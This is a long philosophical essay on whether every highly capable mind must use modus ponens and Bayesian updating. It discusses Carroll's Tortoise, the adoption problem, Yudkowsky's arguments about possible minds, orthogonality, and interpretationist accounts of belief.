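# Whether a highly capable mind must share basic inferential habits such as modus ponens and statistical updating

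## The question and what its terms mean

Modus ponens is the rule for inferring "B" from "A" and "if A then B". Someone who believes that if today is Sunday then the library closes at noon, and who notices that today is Sunday, expects it to close at noon, though few people would call this reasoning. Bayesian updating is a rule for changing degrees of confidence, which philosophers call credences and express as numbers from 0 to 1. After learning evidence E, a person sets their credence in a hypothesis H to their earlier credence in H given E. In daily life people follow the rule only roughly, as when they trust a forecaster more after her forecasts come true.

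A medical test shows the rule at work with numbers. Suppose that 1% of the women in a screening programme have breast cancer. The test detects 90% of the cancers and gives a false alarm in 9% of the women who have none. A woman tests positive. Before the result, a doctor who knew only these figures would have a credence of 0.01 that she has cancer (the prior). The credence after the result is the posterior, and one can find it by counting. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 89 test positive as well. That makes 98 positive results, 9 of them from women with cancer, so the posterior is about 9%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in one line:

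P(cancer given positive) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99) ≈ 0.092

The calculation is simpler in odds. A positive result is ten times as likely from a woman with cancer as from a woman without it (90% against 9%), so it multiplies the odds by ten, from 1:99 to 10:99. A positive result from a second, independent and equally accurate test would multiply them by ten again, bringing the credence to about one half. A negative result on the original test would instead have lowered the credence from 1% to about 0.1%. The rule therefore determines the size of the change as well as its direction, and people mostly get the size wrong. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* gives a nearly identical problem, with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 9.6%, where the correct answer is about 8%, and notes that most people, even physicians, would expect a much higher figure.

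People who disagree about religion, politics and physics still usually infer "B" from "A" and "if A then B", and shift their credences with the evidence in a roughly Bayesian way. The question is whether any highly capable mind, whatever its origin, would have to do the same. A good part of the disagreement arises because people use the words "habit", "capable" and "must" in different senses.

### Habit, belief and norm

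An inferential habit is a stable tendency to move from some states of belief to others, whether or not the thinker can state or endorse it. A small child who has been told "if it's raining, we stay in" and takes her boots off when she sees the rain has the habit of modus ponens, even though she has no opinion about logic. To believe that modus ponens is valid is to believe that "B" cannot be false when "A" and "if A then B" are both true. Many competent adults have the habit without ever having formed that belief.

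Someone can also hold the belief without having the habit. A doctor may have passed an exam on Bayes' theorem and accept every step of the proof, yet still wrongly tell a patient with a positive result that she very probably has cancer. Lewis Carroll wrote a dialogue about an extreme case, in which a Tortoise grants every premise Achilles offers but never draws the conclusion.

An inferential norm is a standard by which a move from some beliefs to others counts as correct or mistaken. It applies even to people who lack the habit and have never heard of the rule. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who has taught statistics to doctors, describes a group of 150 gynaecologists of whom only 21% understood the chances of cancer given a positive test. After he lectured to them for an hour, 87% did. Those who got it wrong before the lecture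 were already mistaken, by a standard that most of the group could not yet meet.

We can ask whether every capable mind uses modus ponens without asking whether the rule is good. Finding a brilliant species that never used it would teach us something about minds, but would not show that "B" can be false when "A" and "if A then B" are true. Likewise, a proof that modus ponens is valid would not show who uses it.

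### What counts as capable

Capability here means success at a wide range of tasks, however the mind achieves it. Defining "intelligent" as "reasons by modus ponens and updates on evidence" would make it true by definition that all intelligent minds share these habits, but it would not show what a mind would have to be like to cure diseases or win wars.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He distinguishes this from "rationality", which some philosophers use to mean something more demanding. He illustrates the difference with Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man will choose agony on Tuesday over the mildest ache on Wednesday.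 Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that the man might still predict and plan flawlessly. A system can therefore be very powerful even if it fails serious normative tests.

The same paper is the source of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The thesis lets goals vary while skill at prediction and planning stays fixed, so a reader can accept it entirely and still suspect that all highly intelligent agents infer in much the same way. But Bostrom also allows that a highly intelligent system might be so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to beliefs or desires. Modus ponens takes a thinker from beliefs to a further belief, so it is not obvious what it would mean for such a system to use it.

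Bostrom's definition of intelligence includes prediction and planning, which can be judged by their results, but it also includes "means-ends reasoning," which is a process. Someone who wants a door open, believes that it will open if she turns the key, and therefore turns the key is already doing something close to modus ponens. If intelligence consists in reasoning this way, part of the answer is built into the definition. Reading the phrase as the ability to find actions that serve one's ends, by any method, avoids this problem.

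The breadth of the tasks matters too. In a discussion on LessWrong, an internet forum about human rationality and AI, one participant proposed counting a mind as sufficiently intelligent if it was effective enough in the real world to threaten his values. He accepted that the flu virus would qualify. Another participant jokingly asked how teaching the virus mathematics was going. The objection is fair, because a virus does one thing extremely well with no inference at all. If success at one thing were enough to count as highly capable, the answer to the question would be a quick and uninteresting no.

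### Three readings of "must"

In its strongest form, the claim that any capable mind must use modus ponens is about every possible mind, and the range of possible minds depends on how broadly one uses the word "mind". Roman Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014) equates all minds with software and argues that there are infinitely many. On that usage, a program that answers "no" to every question is a mind that rejects modus ponens, so the strong claim is false. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* concludes more generally that a claim about all possible AIs is much more doubtful than a claim about at least one. Defenders of the strong claim have one serious reply, which is to deny that the program has a mind. They might say that nothing could believe "if A then B" unless it had some tendency to infer "B" on coming to believe "A". This is a substantial view about what beliefs are, and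 the existence of infinitely many programs does not refute it.

"Must" can also mean that every mind that performs well enough has these habits. The program that always answers "no" is then irrelevant, because it is bad at everything. A sceptic has to describe a mind that succeeds widely without modus ponens or updating. A believer has to argue, ideally with a proof, that any mind that succeeds widely must use them.

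The claim may be only that most capable minds that evolution or engineering is likely to produce will have these habits. This is a forecast, and the evidence for it concerns how such minds come about. It could be true even if minds without these habits could be just as capable, for instance because nobody knows how to build them.

If every possible mind must share basic inferential habits, then so must the minds that perform well and the minds likely to exist. But if some possible minds can lack those habits, the same need not be true of these narrower groups, and much confusion comes from assuming that it is. The dispute about the goals of AI systems has involved the same mistake. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending the modest claim that intelligence and motivation could in theory be independent, then carrying on as if they had shown that we should expect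 almost no relationship between the two. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post from April 2026, avoids this mistake. It first grants that pure reason cannot compel a mind that begins from no assumptions, then argues about a narrower class of agents that arise, persist, improve themselves and compete in rich environments. That is the right order, but the post is about what such agents want, and it would take a separate argument to show anything about how they infer.

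### From moral arguments to modus ponens

Much of the recent discussion grew out of a blog post about morality, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008). Yudkowsky had met people interested in AI who hoped that programmers would not need to give a machine any moral principle, because a sufficiently advanced machine would be bound to arrive at the right one. He replied that for every argument, however convincing it seems to us, some possible mind does not accept it.

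One of his reasons is that a claim about all the minds that could be specified in a trillion bits or fewer has two to the trillionth chances to be false. This argument is weaker than the size of the number suggests. The claim that no bachelor is married has as many chances to be false as there are bachelors, but it is never false, because being unmarried is part of being a bachelor. If a tendency towards modus ponens is likewise part of having beliefs at all, then specifications that lack it do not specify minds, so they are not counterexamples, however many there are.

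Yudkowsky's other reason is that for any mind that assents to an argument, one could build a close copy that does not. He imagines a mind in which a certain transistor outputs +3 volts at the moment the mind assents to some persuasive argument. The copy has a trapdoor under that transistor, and at that moment a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts. The copy obeys the laws of physics just as the original does, but it does not assent. Whether an argument is compelling therefore depends on the mind that processes it. Yudkowsky thinks people resist this conclusion because they imagine a ghost in the machine, a core of reasonableness that looks over the mind's code and overrules it when the code is silly.

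The recipe works for any single argument, but a mind that balks on one occasion, at one transistor, still has the general tendency to use modus ponens. One could install a grey man for every occasion on which the mind was about to use it, but the more of them one installs, the harder it is to say that the thing still believes the premises. A commenter under the post raised a related doubt by imagining an uploaded copy of the commenter, joined to a device that resets the copy whenever somebody asks whether the sky is blue. The commenter would call the upload a mind and the device something outside it. Someone who finds that natural will probably also say that the grey man is outside the mind, and that he interfered with its output although the mind itself was persuaded.

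Yudkowsky meant his point to cover evidence as well as ethics. Two agents watch four red balls and one white ball come out of a barrel. One then gives the next ball a 5/7 chance of being red, and the other gives it 2/7. Both have followed Bayes' rule, but they began with different beliefs about the barrel. The example is evidence against the claim that all minds must agree, but not against the claim that all minds must update, since both agents do.

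A 2013 LessWrong post argued that no argument is universally compelling, even in mathematics and science. It was responding to a reader who had said that those fields obviously contain such arguments, whatever one thinks about morality. According to the post, some possible minds do not recognise modus ponens, some reason against induction, and some begin from assumptions that prevent them from ever learning anything. The post conceded that such minds would be unlikely to evolve and would probably not survive for long if somebody programmed one. It is easier to imagine a mind that gets on well in the world but that no argument could move on one particular question, such as the age of the earth.

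Critics replied that nobody had meant "universal" so broadly. In 2008, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked who doubted that irrational minds are possible, since we meet them every day. The commenter thought the view worth discussing was that some arguments would compel any sufficiently rational mind. In the 2013 exchange, a critic illustrated this objection with a mind that does not want to die, believes that drinking a certain poison will kill it, and concludes that it should drink the poison. It drinks the poison and dies, so it is no longer a mind. The critic argued that some arguments are compelling to all minds that can function in a moderately complex environment, at least in mathematics.

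The claim that functioning or sane minds share our basic inferences is empty if "functioning" or "sane" just means "accepts the arguments we accept". One participant observed that the same method could make it a universal truth that ice cream is delicious, by refusing to call anything that disagrees a mind. Two definitions avoid this problem. Another participant suggested that a sufficiently sane mind is one with a strong enough tendency to reach true conclusions from a wide enough variety of evidence. This definition does not mention modus ponens. We expect such a mind to use modus ponens because we think the rule leads from truths to truths, but that expectation could be mistaken. The critic with the poison similarly defined a functioning mind as one that tends to get what it desires more often than it would if it did not desire it. Under either definition, the claim that functioning minds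 share our basic inferences is substantive and needs an argument.

Yudkowsky and those who extended his claim are right about every possible mind if "mind" includes any program or physical system that processes arguments. They are also right, however broadly the word is used, that a rule's correctness cannot depend on everyone accepting it. The age of the earth is not a matter of opinion just because there is someone whom fossils will never persuade. The critics are right that the possibility of a hopeless reasoner is not evidence about capable ones.

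The critics have not shown that capable minds must infer as we do. The poisoned mind made one fatal mistake, and plenty of organisms avoid poison without inferring anything. Not every lapse does harm, either. As one participant pointed out in the 2013 exchange, people often benefit from ignoring sound arguments on subjects where the truth is unpopular. Another asked how any mind could ignore modus ponens and still function, and was told that it might do so in some situations and not in others. That seems correct, so the plausible version of the critics' claim is that capable minds generally, but not always, infer as we do.

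The minds that people are likely to build got less attention, but in 2008 a commenter who signed as "Unknown" argued that programmers will not pick at random from the space of possible minds, however wide it is. They will give a machine assumptions and ways of arguing that they themselves find acceptable. If that is right, the machines may well infer as their makers do, even if a stranger design would have worked equally well.

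## Using modus ponens and accepting it as true

Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) is a dialogue about a small piece of Euclid. The Tortoise has Achilles write down two premises and a conclusion:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

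The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him to accept Z by logic. He has not yet granted that Z follows, so Achilles asks him to grant it:

- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts C as soon as Achilles writes it in the notebook. He now accepts both premises of a modus ponens, "A and B" and "if A and B, then Z", but he still does not accept Z. Achilles protests that anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z. The Tortoise answers that this is another "if" statement, whose truth somebody might fail to see, so Achilles writes down D, "if A, B and C are true, Z must be true". The Tortoise accepts D as well. When Achilles says that Logic will now force him to accept Z, the Tortoise has him write that down as E. Some months later Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise says they have recorded a thousand and one steps, with several million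 to come.

No added premise can help, because each one is a conditional with all the earlier premises in its "if" part and Z in its "then" part. The Tortoise never infers the "then" part of a conditional from the conditional and its "if" part, so he can't use any of them to reach Z. A general statement of modus ponens would only be another premise, and he would need to make the same kind of inference to use it. The original premises were already sufficient, since Z cannot be false if A and B are true, so the Tortoise lacks the habit of making the inference rather than any belief he needs for it.

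So anyone who draws conclusions must at some point move from some beliefs to another without relying on a further belief that the move is a good one. A basic rule is one that a thinker uses in this way, without relying on any other rule or on a belief about the rule itself. The dialogue also raises the question of how anyone could justify a basic rule, but that question is separate, because the Tortoise might have an excellent justification for modus ponens and still not use it.

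*Created Already In Motion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) applies the lesson of the Tortoise to minds in general. The Tortoise needs a "dynamic", a process that adds Y to his beliefs whenever he already believes X and "if X then Y". A rock has no such process, so it would never infer Y, however many premises it was given. A dynamic is something that happens in a physical system over time, so writing the rule on paper does not produce one. A mind must therefore be "created already in motion", because no argument could give it its first dynamic.

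A commenter tried to restart the regress by suggesting that the mind would need another dynamic containing an instruction to run this one, and so on. The reply was that dynamics are processes, not statements. That seems right. The Tortoise can always ask for a reason to make a transition, but the transition can happen without one.

Yudkowsky's own example shows that modus ponens alone would not make a mind act on its conclusions. In the example, a mind believes that if a toddler is on the train tracks, then pulling the toddler off is "fuzzle", and it also believes that a toddler is on the tracks. It concludes by modus ponens that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle, but it does nothing unless it also has a dynamic that turns conclusions about what is fuzzle into action.

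The argument also works for bad rules. Suppose an engineer builds a program that adds "A" whenever it finds "B" and "if A then B". This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, but the program can draw conclusions as any other does, without a premise that supports its rule. As another commenter objected, a thinker has to start with some rule, but that does not show that the rule is a good one.

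### The adoption problem

Saul Kripke argued in lectures in 1974 that a thinker who lacked certain rules, such as modus ponens, could not acquire them by learning that they are correct. Romina Padró, who now publishes as Birman, developed his argument under the name of the adoption problem. *How to Adopt a Logic* (Cohnitz and Nicolai 2021) traces the problem back to W. V. O. Quine. In 1936 Quine used Carroll's dialogue to argue against the idea that logic rests on conventions. Conventions are general, so people would already need logic to apply them to a given case. Quine later held that people could revise even the laws of logic in light of experience, much as they revise physics. Kripke thought that this view was open to Quine's own earlier objection.

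In *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, Fairbank and Hlobil (2025) retell Kripke's example of someone who believes that all ravens are black but cannot say whether the raven in a closed box is black. You tell him that every universal statement implies each of its instances. He believes you but still cannot say, because he cannot move from "all" to a given instance, an inference called universal instantiation. He would need to make that inference to apply what you told him about every universal statement to the particular statement "all ravens are black".

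The argument can be set out as follows:

1. To adopt a rule is to begin inferring by it, having been unable to do so before, because one has accepted it as correct.
2. Accepting a rule can guide someone's inferences only if they reason from it, with the rule as a premise.
3. Every rule of inference is general and conditional: whenever one has premises of a certain form, one may infer a conclusion of a certain form. Reasoning from such a premise takes universal instantiation and modus ponens.
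4. So anyone who lacks one of these two rules cannot adopt it.
5. Anyone who already has it has nothing left to adopt.
6. So nobody can adopt universal instantiation or modus ponens.

Fiore (2022), in *What the Adoption Problem Does Not Show*, writes out the reasoning line by line, which makes it easy to see where a learner gets stuck. Take Harry, a character of Padró's, and suppose that he can instantiate but has never used modus ponens. He believes that today is Sunday and that if today is Sunday then the library closes at noon. Having accepted modus ponens, he would have to reason like this:

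- Whenever you accept "if x then y" and also accept x, accept y. (The rule.)
- If you accept both "if today is Sunday, the library closes at noon" and "today is Sunday", accept "the library closes at noon". (By instantiation.)
- You do accept both. (Given.)
- So accept "the library closes at noon". (By modus ponens.)

Harry never reaches the last line. As Fairbank and Hlobil explain, this means that no argument leads from what he accepts to the conclusion by rules he can use. It is not a prediction about psychology. Everyone in this debate can accept that people's reasoning can change, because the argument is only about change that comes from accepting a rule.

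### Whether a rule can guide without serving as a premise

Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, reject the idea that a rule guides people only when they reason from it (premise 2). Anyone who thinks people can adopt rules of inference must think that inferring can consist in following a rule. If following a rule always meant inferring something from it, every inference would require an earlier one, and nobody could finish any. So some rules must guide people directly. Their example is a tennis player who decides to come to the net after his first serve and stay back after his second. He can follow this plan without stopping to infer what it requires.

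They also question the argument's assumption that the thinker must have any habits needed to apply a rule before he receives it. Perhaps the statement of universal instantiation could start both the habit of making ordinary inferences about ravens and the habit of applying the rule to ravens at the same time.

The tennis player shows that rules can guide people without inference, but he has spent his life treating particular situations as cases of general plans. It is less clear that such a plan could guide someone who had never applied anything general to a particular case. If it could, he would be making the transition from plan to action without argument.

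Boghossian and Wright do not think their objections make adoption possible. They replace the original problem with one about understanding. Suppose Harry understands the word "all" well enough to look at a tray and judge correctly that all the biscuits on it are chocolate fingers, but he never infers anything about a particular biscuit from a statement about all of them. Any statement of universal instantiation will itself contain "all" or an equivalent, and Harry will read it in his own limited sense, in which it implies nothing about instances. If hearing it still makes him start instantiating, it has triggered the inferences without his learning from it what to do. If his understanding of "all" already committed him to instantiating, he has merely noticed an old commitment. Boghossian and Wright think the same difficulty arises for "if", and for any other logical word that has no definition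 in simpler terms within the language.

This version of the problem is harder to avoid because it doesn't depend on any account of how rules guide people. But it depends on the possibility that someone could partly understand "all" without inferring particular cases from general claims. Some philosophers deny that this is possible, as others deny that anyone could understand "if" without using modus ponens.

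### Training, coaching and surgery

Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, object to how Padró interprets "because" in the definition of adoption (premise 1). She requires that accepting the rule be the learner's sole reason and explanation for inferring by it, which excludes training. They reply that nobody could learn any skill under that requirement. A high jumper cannot do a Fosbury Flop, which means going over the bar backwards, just by believing a description of it. The jumper has to turn the description into instructions and practise until the movements become automatic. If that is a rational way to learn to jump, they see no reason to demand more of someone learning to infer.

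Their first idea was that Harry could train himself, but they found that this fails. If he keeps telling himself to infer an instance from some universal statement he believes, he will draw useless conclusions at random moments, because the instruction does not specify when to make the inference. He could add that he should do it whenever he wants to know about a particular thing and believes something about all things of its kind. But the instruction would then be general and conditional, so following it would require inferences much like the ones he cannot make.

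A coach can help Harry overcome the difficulty. Suppose Harry believes that all the animals in a movie talk and that Alex is one of them, and he wants to know about Alex. The coach then says, "Infer that Alex talks." After many such drills, Harry starts making these inferences unprompted. Devitt and Roberts count this as adoption because accepting the rule led Harry to hire the coach. They grant that he could choose brain surgery for the same reason, but find this less interesting because he would not be learning anything.

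Coaching works because the coach recognises when a general rule applies to a particular case, which is the step Harry lacks. Devitt and Roberts assume that Harry has already made other kinds of inference and so understands the coach's instructions. They accept that he would otherwise be unteachable. Coaching can therefore give a thinker a new basic rule, but not its first transition.

Whether we call this adoption matters little to the question of which habits minds must have. Most thinkers who use modus ponens never adopted the rule in any sense. Devitt and Roberts suppose that our ancestors were using it millions of years before anyone stated it, having acquired it through evolution and through learning without explicit instruction. An engineer can install a habit in a program by changing its code, without persuading the program of anything. The boundary between persuading a mind and altering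 it may not be sharp. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed that a weak signal can give a programmable mind a new dynamic, whereas a rock would first have to be built into a machine.

### How much a thinker needs to begin with

Cohnitz and Nicolai question how much logic one needs in order to apply a rule (premise 3). They imagine someone who never infers that something has a property from the fact that a particular thing has it. He is told that if a predicate holds of an individual, then something satisfies it. He agrees that this piece of paper is white, and concludes without difficulty that something is white. To do this he needs modus ponens, but not full universal instantiation. He only has to replace a letter in a pattern with a particular expression, which they call schematic substitution. They argue that anyone who speaks a language made of recombinable parts can already do this,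 since whoever understands "Sam kisses Martin" also understands "Martin kisses Sam".

On this account, someone who has modus ponens and schematic substitution can then adopt universal instantiation itself, along with most other rules. Cohnitz and Nicolai concede that a thinker starting from nothing could not adopt unrestricted modus ponens. They add that most real proposals to revise logic involve dropping or restricting a rule, and simply dropping a rule requires no adoption. Intuitionists, for example, give up the law that every statement is either true or not true.

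Fiore points out that this does not refute Padró as she defines her terms. Each schematic substitution is already a case of universal instantiation, so the learner is not the complete novice that her definition requires. But he thinks the definition is too strict for the question of whether people can revise their reasoning. He describes Barry, who instantiates universal statements about statements but suspends judgement whenever a universal statement is about anything else, such as ravens. The rule "if you accept a universal statement, accept each of its instances" is about statements, so Barry can apply it. He then infers "this raven is black" from "all ravens are black", which he had never been willing to do. In weak adoption, as Fiore calls this, a learner who used to break a rule systematically, though not always, now follows it because he has accepted it.

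Barry can weakly adopt modus ponens too. Suppose that he suspends judgement whenever he faces "if A then B" and "A", but accepts a conclusion when he accepts some premises and believes that they entail it. Once he learns that "A" and "if A then B" together entail "B", he can instantiate this principle and accept "B". Fiore leaves open whether Barry was already using modus ponens under another name. With his old rule, he detached a conclusion from a claim about entailment, and with the new one he detaches it from a conditional. It would be a stretch to say that he began with nothing like modus ponens, so the example shows only that a thinker can extend the habit from a narrow range of cases to a wide one.

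Finn (2019), in *Limiting logical pluralism*, draws a much stronger conclusion from the adoption problem. Logical pluralists think that several different systems of logic are equally worth choosing. Finn replies that all rules of inference are general and conditional, so anyone who applies one already needs universal instantiation and modus ponens. These two rules are special because they govern their own application. Rewriting modus ponens without the "if", as "from P, and not both P and not-Q, infer Q", does not avoid the problem, because one still has to recognise when those premises hold and then infer Q. Finn argues that the rule that takes "P" and "Q" to "P and Q" is different, because rules in general do not have the form of an "and" statement. Finn concludes that the pluralist can choose among logics only if those logics all share universal instantiation and modus ponens.

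Cohnitz and Nicolai's work suggests that universal instantiation is not required, since schematic substitution can fill the role Finn gives it. Restricted forms of modus ponens may also be enough. Advocates of the Logic of Paradox, which lets some sentences be both true and false, reject modus ponens as a rule for all sentences. Cohnitz and Nicolai argue that a version restricted to sentences that are not both true and false would still let a thinker adopt new rules.

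Even if Finn is right about logics, her conclusion is about thinkers who apply rules that they represent. Devitt and Roberts give the example of an old mechanical calculator, which adds by following an algorithm that its gears embody but that it does not represent. General conditionals such as "whenever this wheel passes nine, the next one moves up by one" describe what the gears do, but the calculator does not instantiate those conditionals or detach anything from them. A mind whose transitions all worked like this would not need Finn's two rules to apply its own.

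Unlike modus ponens, Bayesian updating has a rule that a person can follow without already having the habit it describes. The rule is also general and conditional, so applying it takes something like instantiation and modus ponens, along with some arithmetic, but it doesn't require already being a Bayesian. The gynaecologists who learned to interpret a positive test after an hour's lecture did something close to adopting the rule. Believing it is still not enough, as shown by the doctor who can prove Bayes' theorem but misleads her patients. But a thinker who lacks the habit of updating could acquire it by argument, provided she already has the other habits.

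### Two programs

Suppose two programs tell visitors when a library closes. One, the sentence program, stores "today is Sunday" and "if today is Sunday, the library closes at noon". Whenever a stored sentence matches the "if" part of a stored conditional, a built-in step adds the "then" part to the store. The other, the wired program, has a connection, built in by its makers, from the state it is in on Sundays to the state in which it reports that the library closes at noon. It contains no conditionals. On Sundays, the two programs give the same answer.

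The sentence program uses modus ponens, although none of its stored sentences is about modus ponens. If an engineer removed the built-in step and stored the sentence "modus ponens is valid" in its place, the program would be in the Tortoise's position. The wired program does not use modus ponens, because it goes from A to B without having the conditional "if A then B". The conditional "if it is Sunday, the program reports noon" is part of a description of the wiring, not part of the program. The wire embodies a rule for passing from this particular A to this particular B, while modus ponens covers every A and B for which one has the conditional.

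The two programs differ in how they can be changed. If we give the sentence program the new conditional "if today is a holiday, the library is shut", it will conclude on the next holiday that the library is shut, with no change to its machinery. If we delete the old conditional, it will no longer conclude on Sundays that the library closes at noon. An engineer would have to rewire the wired program to make either change. So however many correct answers a program gives about Sundays, we can't tell from them whether it uses modus ponens. We have to look at what it does with conditionals that are new to it.

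A wired program that grew its own connections would be a harder case. Suppose it forms a new wire whenever one state regularly follows another. One might then say that the wires are its conditionals. That description becomes more plausible the more the program can do with the wires, such as adding one because of somebody's report, rejecting one, or using one to work out what would happen on another day. There may be no exact point at which it starts to use modus ponens.

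A program could also reach the same answer by statistical updating. It could store a credence of 0.95 that the library closes at noon given that it is Sunday. On learning that it is Sunday, it would adopt 0.95 as its credence that the library closes at noon. It would then be confident of the right answer without applying modus ponens to an "if" sentence.

Any mind, evolved or built, that reaches new beliefs from old ones must therefore make some transitions without relying on an argument for them. It does not follow that modus ponens is among those transitions, or that any one transition is common to all minds. The Tortoise, for example, could have reached Z without modus ponens if he had been in the habit of going straight from A and B to Z. Someone might deny that the wired program has beliefs, or doubt that anything built that way could be very capable, but Carroll's regress supports neither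 objection.

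## Whether having beliefs requires modus ponens

Many people would hesitate to say that a program wired to report every Sunday that the library closes at noon believes anything about libraries. If they are right, and the program lacks beliefs because it does not infer, then having beliefs may require some inferential habits. Philosophers have defended this claim by asking how anyone could work out what a creature believes and what it takes to understand the word "if".

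### Working out what a creature believes

In essays of the 1970s, Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows nothing of a speaker's language. The interpreter can observe what happens around the speaker and which sentences she accepts as true. He doesn't know what the sentences mean or what she believes, and he can't work out either without assuming something about the other. In Davidson's everyday example, two people watch a ketch sail past, and one of them admires the handsome "yawl". (The two kinds of boat differ in where the rear mast stands.) He may have misjudged the boat, or he may use "yawl" as other people use "ketch". If his eyesight is good and his view is clear, he probably just uses the word differently. Davidson concluded that interpreters have to assume that people are mostly right and mostly consistent, an assumption known as the principle of charity.

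Daniel Dennett reached a similar view by thinking about prediction. Someone playing against a chess computer can predict its moves without studying its circuits, by asking which move would be best for it given the rules and the aim of winning. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour in this way. He thought such predictions would be useless unless we also assumed that the system believes what follows from its beliefs. Suppose that a mouse believes there is a cat on the left, and that if there is a cat on the left then the cheese is not worth the risk. If the mouse might draw any conclusion from these beliefs, or none, we cannot use them to predict where it will go.

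One can put these thoughts together into an argument for modus ponens:

1. A creature has a belief only if an interpreter who knew all about its behaviour and surroundings could ascribe that belief to it.
2. An interpreter has grounds for ascribing one set of beliefs rather than another only if he assumes that the creature is mostly rational.
3. So any creature that has beliefs is mostly rational.
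4. A creature that does not use modus ponens is not mostly rational.
5. So any creature that has beliefs uses modus ponens.

One objection to premise 1 is that beliefs are brain states, and a brain could contain them in such disorder that nobody could decipher them. Davidson would reply that nothing would then make a given state the belief that it is raining rather than the belief that it is Tuesday. A state's content depends partly on what prompts it, what else the creature believes and what the creature does as a result. This is a good reply if the disorder is complete, but it leaves open how much order a believer needs, and premise 4 depends on that.

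Christopher Cherniak, writing in the 1980s, agreed that a creature that made no sound inferences would have no beliefs. But he thought that an assumption like Dennett's, taken literally, was too strong, because by that standard nobody would believe anything. Any belief has infinitely many consequences, nearly all of them useless, and checking even a modest stock of beliefs for consistency can take longer than any creature has. Under the weaker condition he called minimal rationality, a believer must make some of the sound inferences that would seem to serve its purposes, but need not make all of them or any particular one.

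After an unusual brain injury, a hypothetical woman never infers the "then" part of a conditional, even when she accepts the conditional and its "if" part. She still reasons with "all", "and" and "either ... or", plans her day, and notices when two of her beliefs conflict. She is a counterexample to premise 4, because an interpreter would have plenty of evidence about what she thinks of her friends, her job and the trains, and would be puzzled only by her sentences containing "if".

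Her injury would have to be narrow, though. Suppose she believes that her train is either late or cancelled, learns that it is not cancelled, and concludes that it is late. This is much the same inference as using modus ponens on "if the train is not cancelled, it is late." If she had lost every inference of that kind, she could not rule out possibilities, and it is hard to see how she could still plan her day. Cherniak seems right that a believer can do without any given rule, but rules depend on one another more than the players in a football team do, so a mind that lacked modus ponens in every form might lack a great deal else.

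The interpreter might also begin to suspect that the injured woman no longer means by "if" what other people mean by it.

### The argument from the meaning of "if"

In his half of *Blind Reasoning*, a two-part exchange with Williamson from 2003, Paul Boghossian gives an example of an inference and asks what justifies it. He believes that if today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall. The calendar shows that it is the 20th, so he concludes that she is playing.

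It is not enough that modus ponens is valid. Someone could go straight from "x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers, and n is greater than 2" to "xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ". This step never leads from truth to falsehood, as Andrew Wiles showed when he proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but a person who knew nothing of the proof would have no right to take it. Nor can every inference wait for an argument that it is valid, or Carroll's regress would begin. Some inferences must therefore be blind, in that the thinker has no supporting argument for them, and yet blameless. Boghossian explains how this is possible by appeal to what it takes to have the concept "if":

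1. To believe "if A then B", a thinker must have the concept "if".
2. To have that concept, a thinker must be disposed to infer "B" from "A" and "if A then B".
3. So anyone who believes a conditional is disposed to use modus ponens.
4. Nobody is to blame for making an inference without which they could not have had the thought in the first place.
5. So thinkers may use modus ponens blamelessly, even if they have no argument for it.

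The argument up to step 3 is about what thinkers do, and the rest is about whether they do it properly. Even if every step is correct, the argument doesn't apply to a mind that has no conditional beliefs. Such a mind might believe that today is Sunday and that the library is shut, but never believe anything of the form "if A then B". Showing that every mind uses modus ponens would also require showing that every mind has conditional beliefs, which Boghossian does not claim.

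### McGee's election

Premise 2 is in trouble if someone can understand "if" perfectly well and still refuse an inference by modus ponens. The logician Vann McGee (1985), in *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, argued that sensible people refuse such inferences. Polls before the American presidential election of 1980 put the Republican Ronald Reagan far ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People who had seen the polls had good reason to believe both of these:

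- If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
- A Republican will win.

Modus ponens leads from there to "if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will". But they had no reason to believe that, because if Reagan lost, Carter would almost certainly win.

The gap can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that Reagan had an 80% chance of winning, Carter 19% and Anderson 1%. The first premise is certain, since Reagan and Anderson were the only Republicans in the race. The second has a probability of 81%. But given that Reagan loses, the probability that Anderson wins is only 5% (1% divided by 20%).

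In another of McGee's examples, he sees what looks like a large fish struggling in a distant net. If the creature is a fish, then if it has lungs, it is a lungfish. He believes that it is a fish, but he does not conclude that if it has lungs, it is a lungfish, because lungfish are rare and a creature with lungs in that net would more probably be a porpoise. In all his examples, the "then" part of the main premise is itself a conditional. He thinks we accept such a premise because we accept a simpler one, such as "if a Republican wins and Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will". The principle that lets us move from "if A and B, then C" to "if A, then if B then C" is called exportation.

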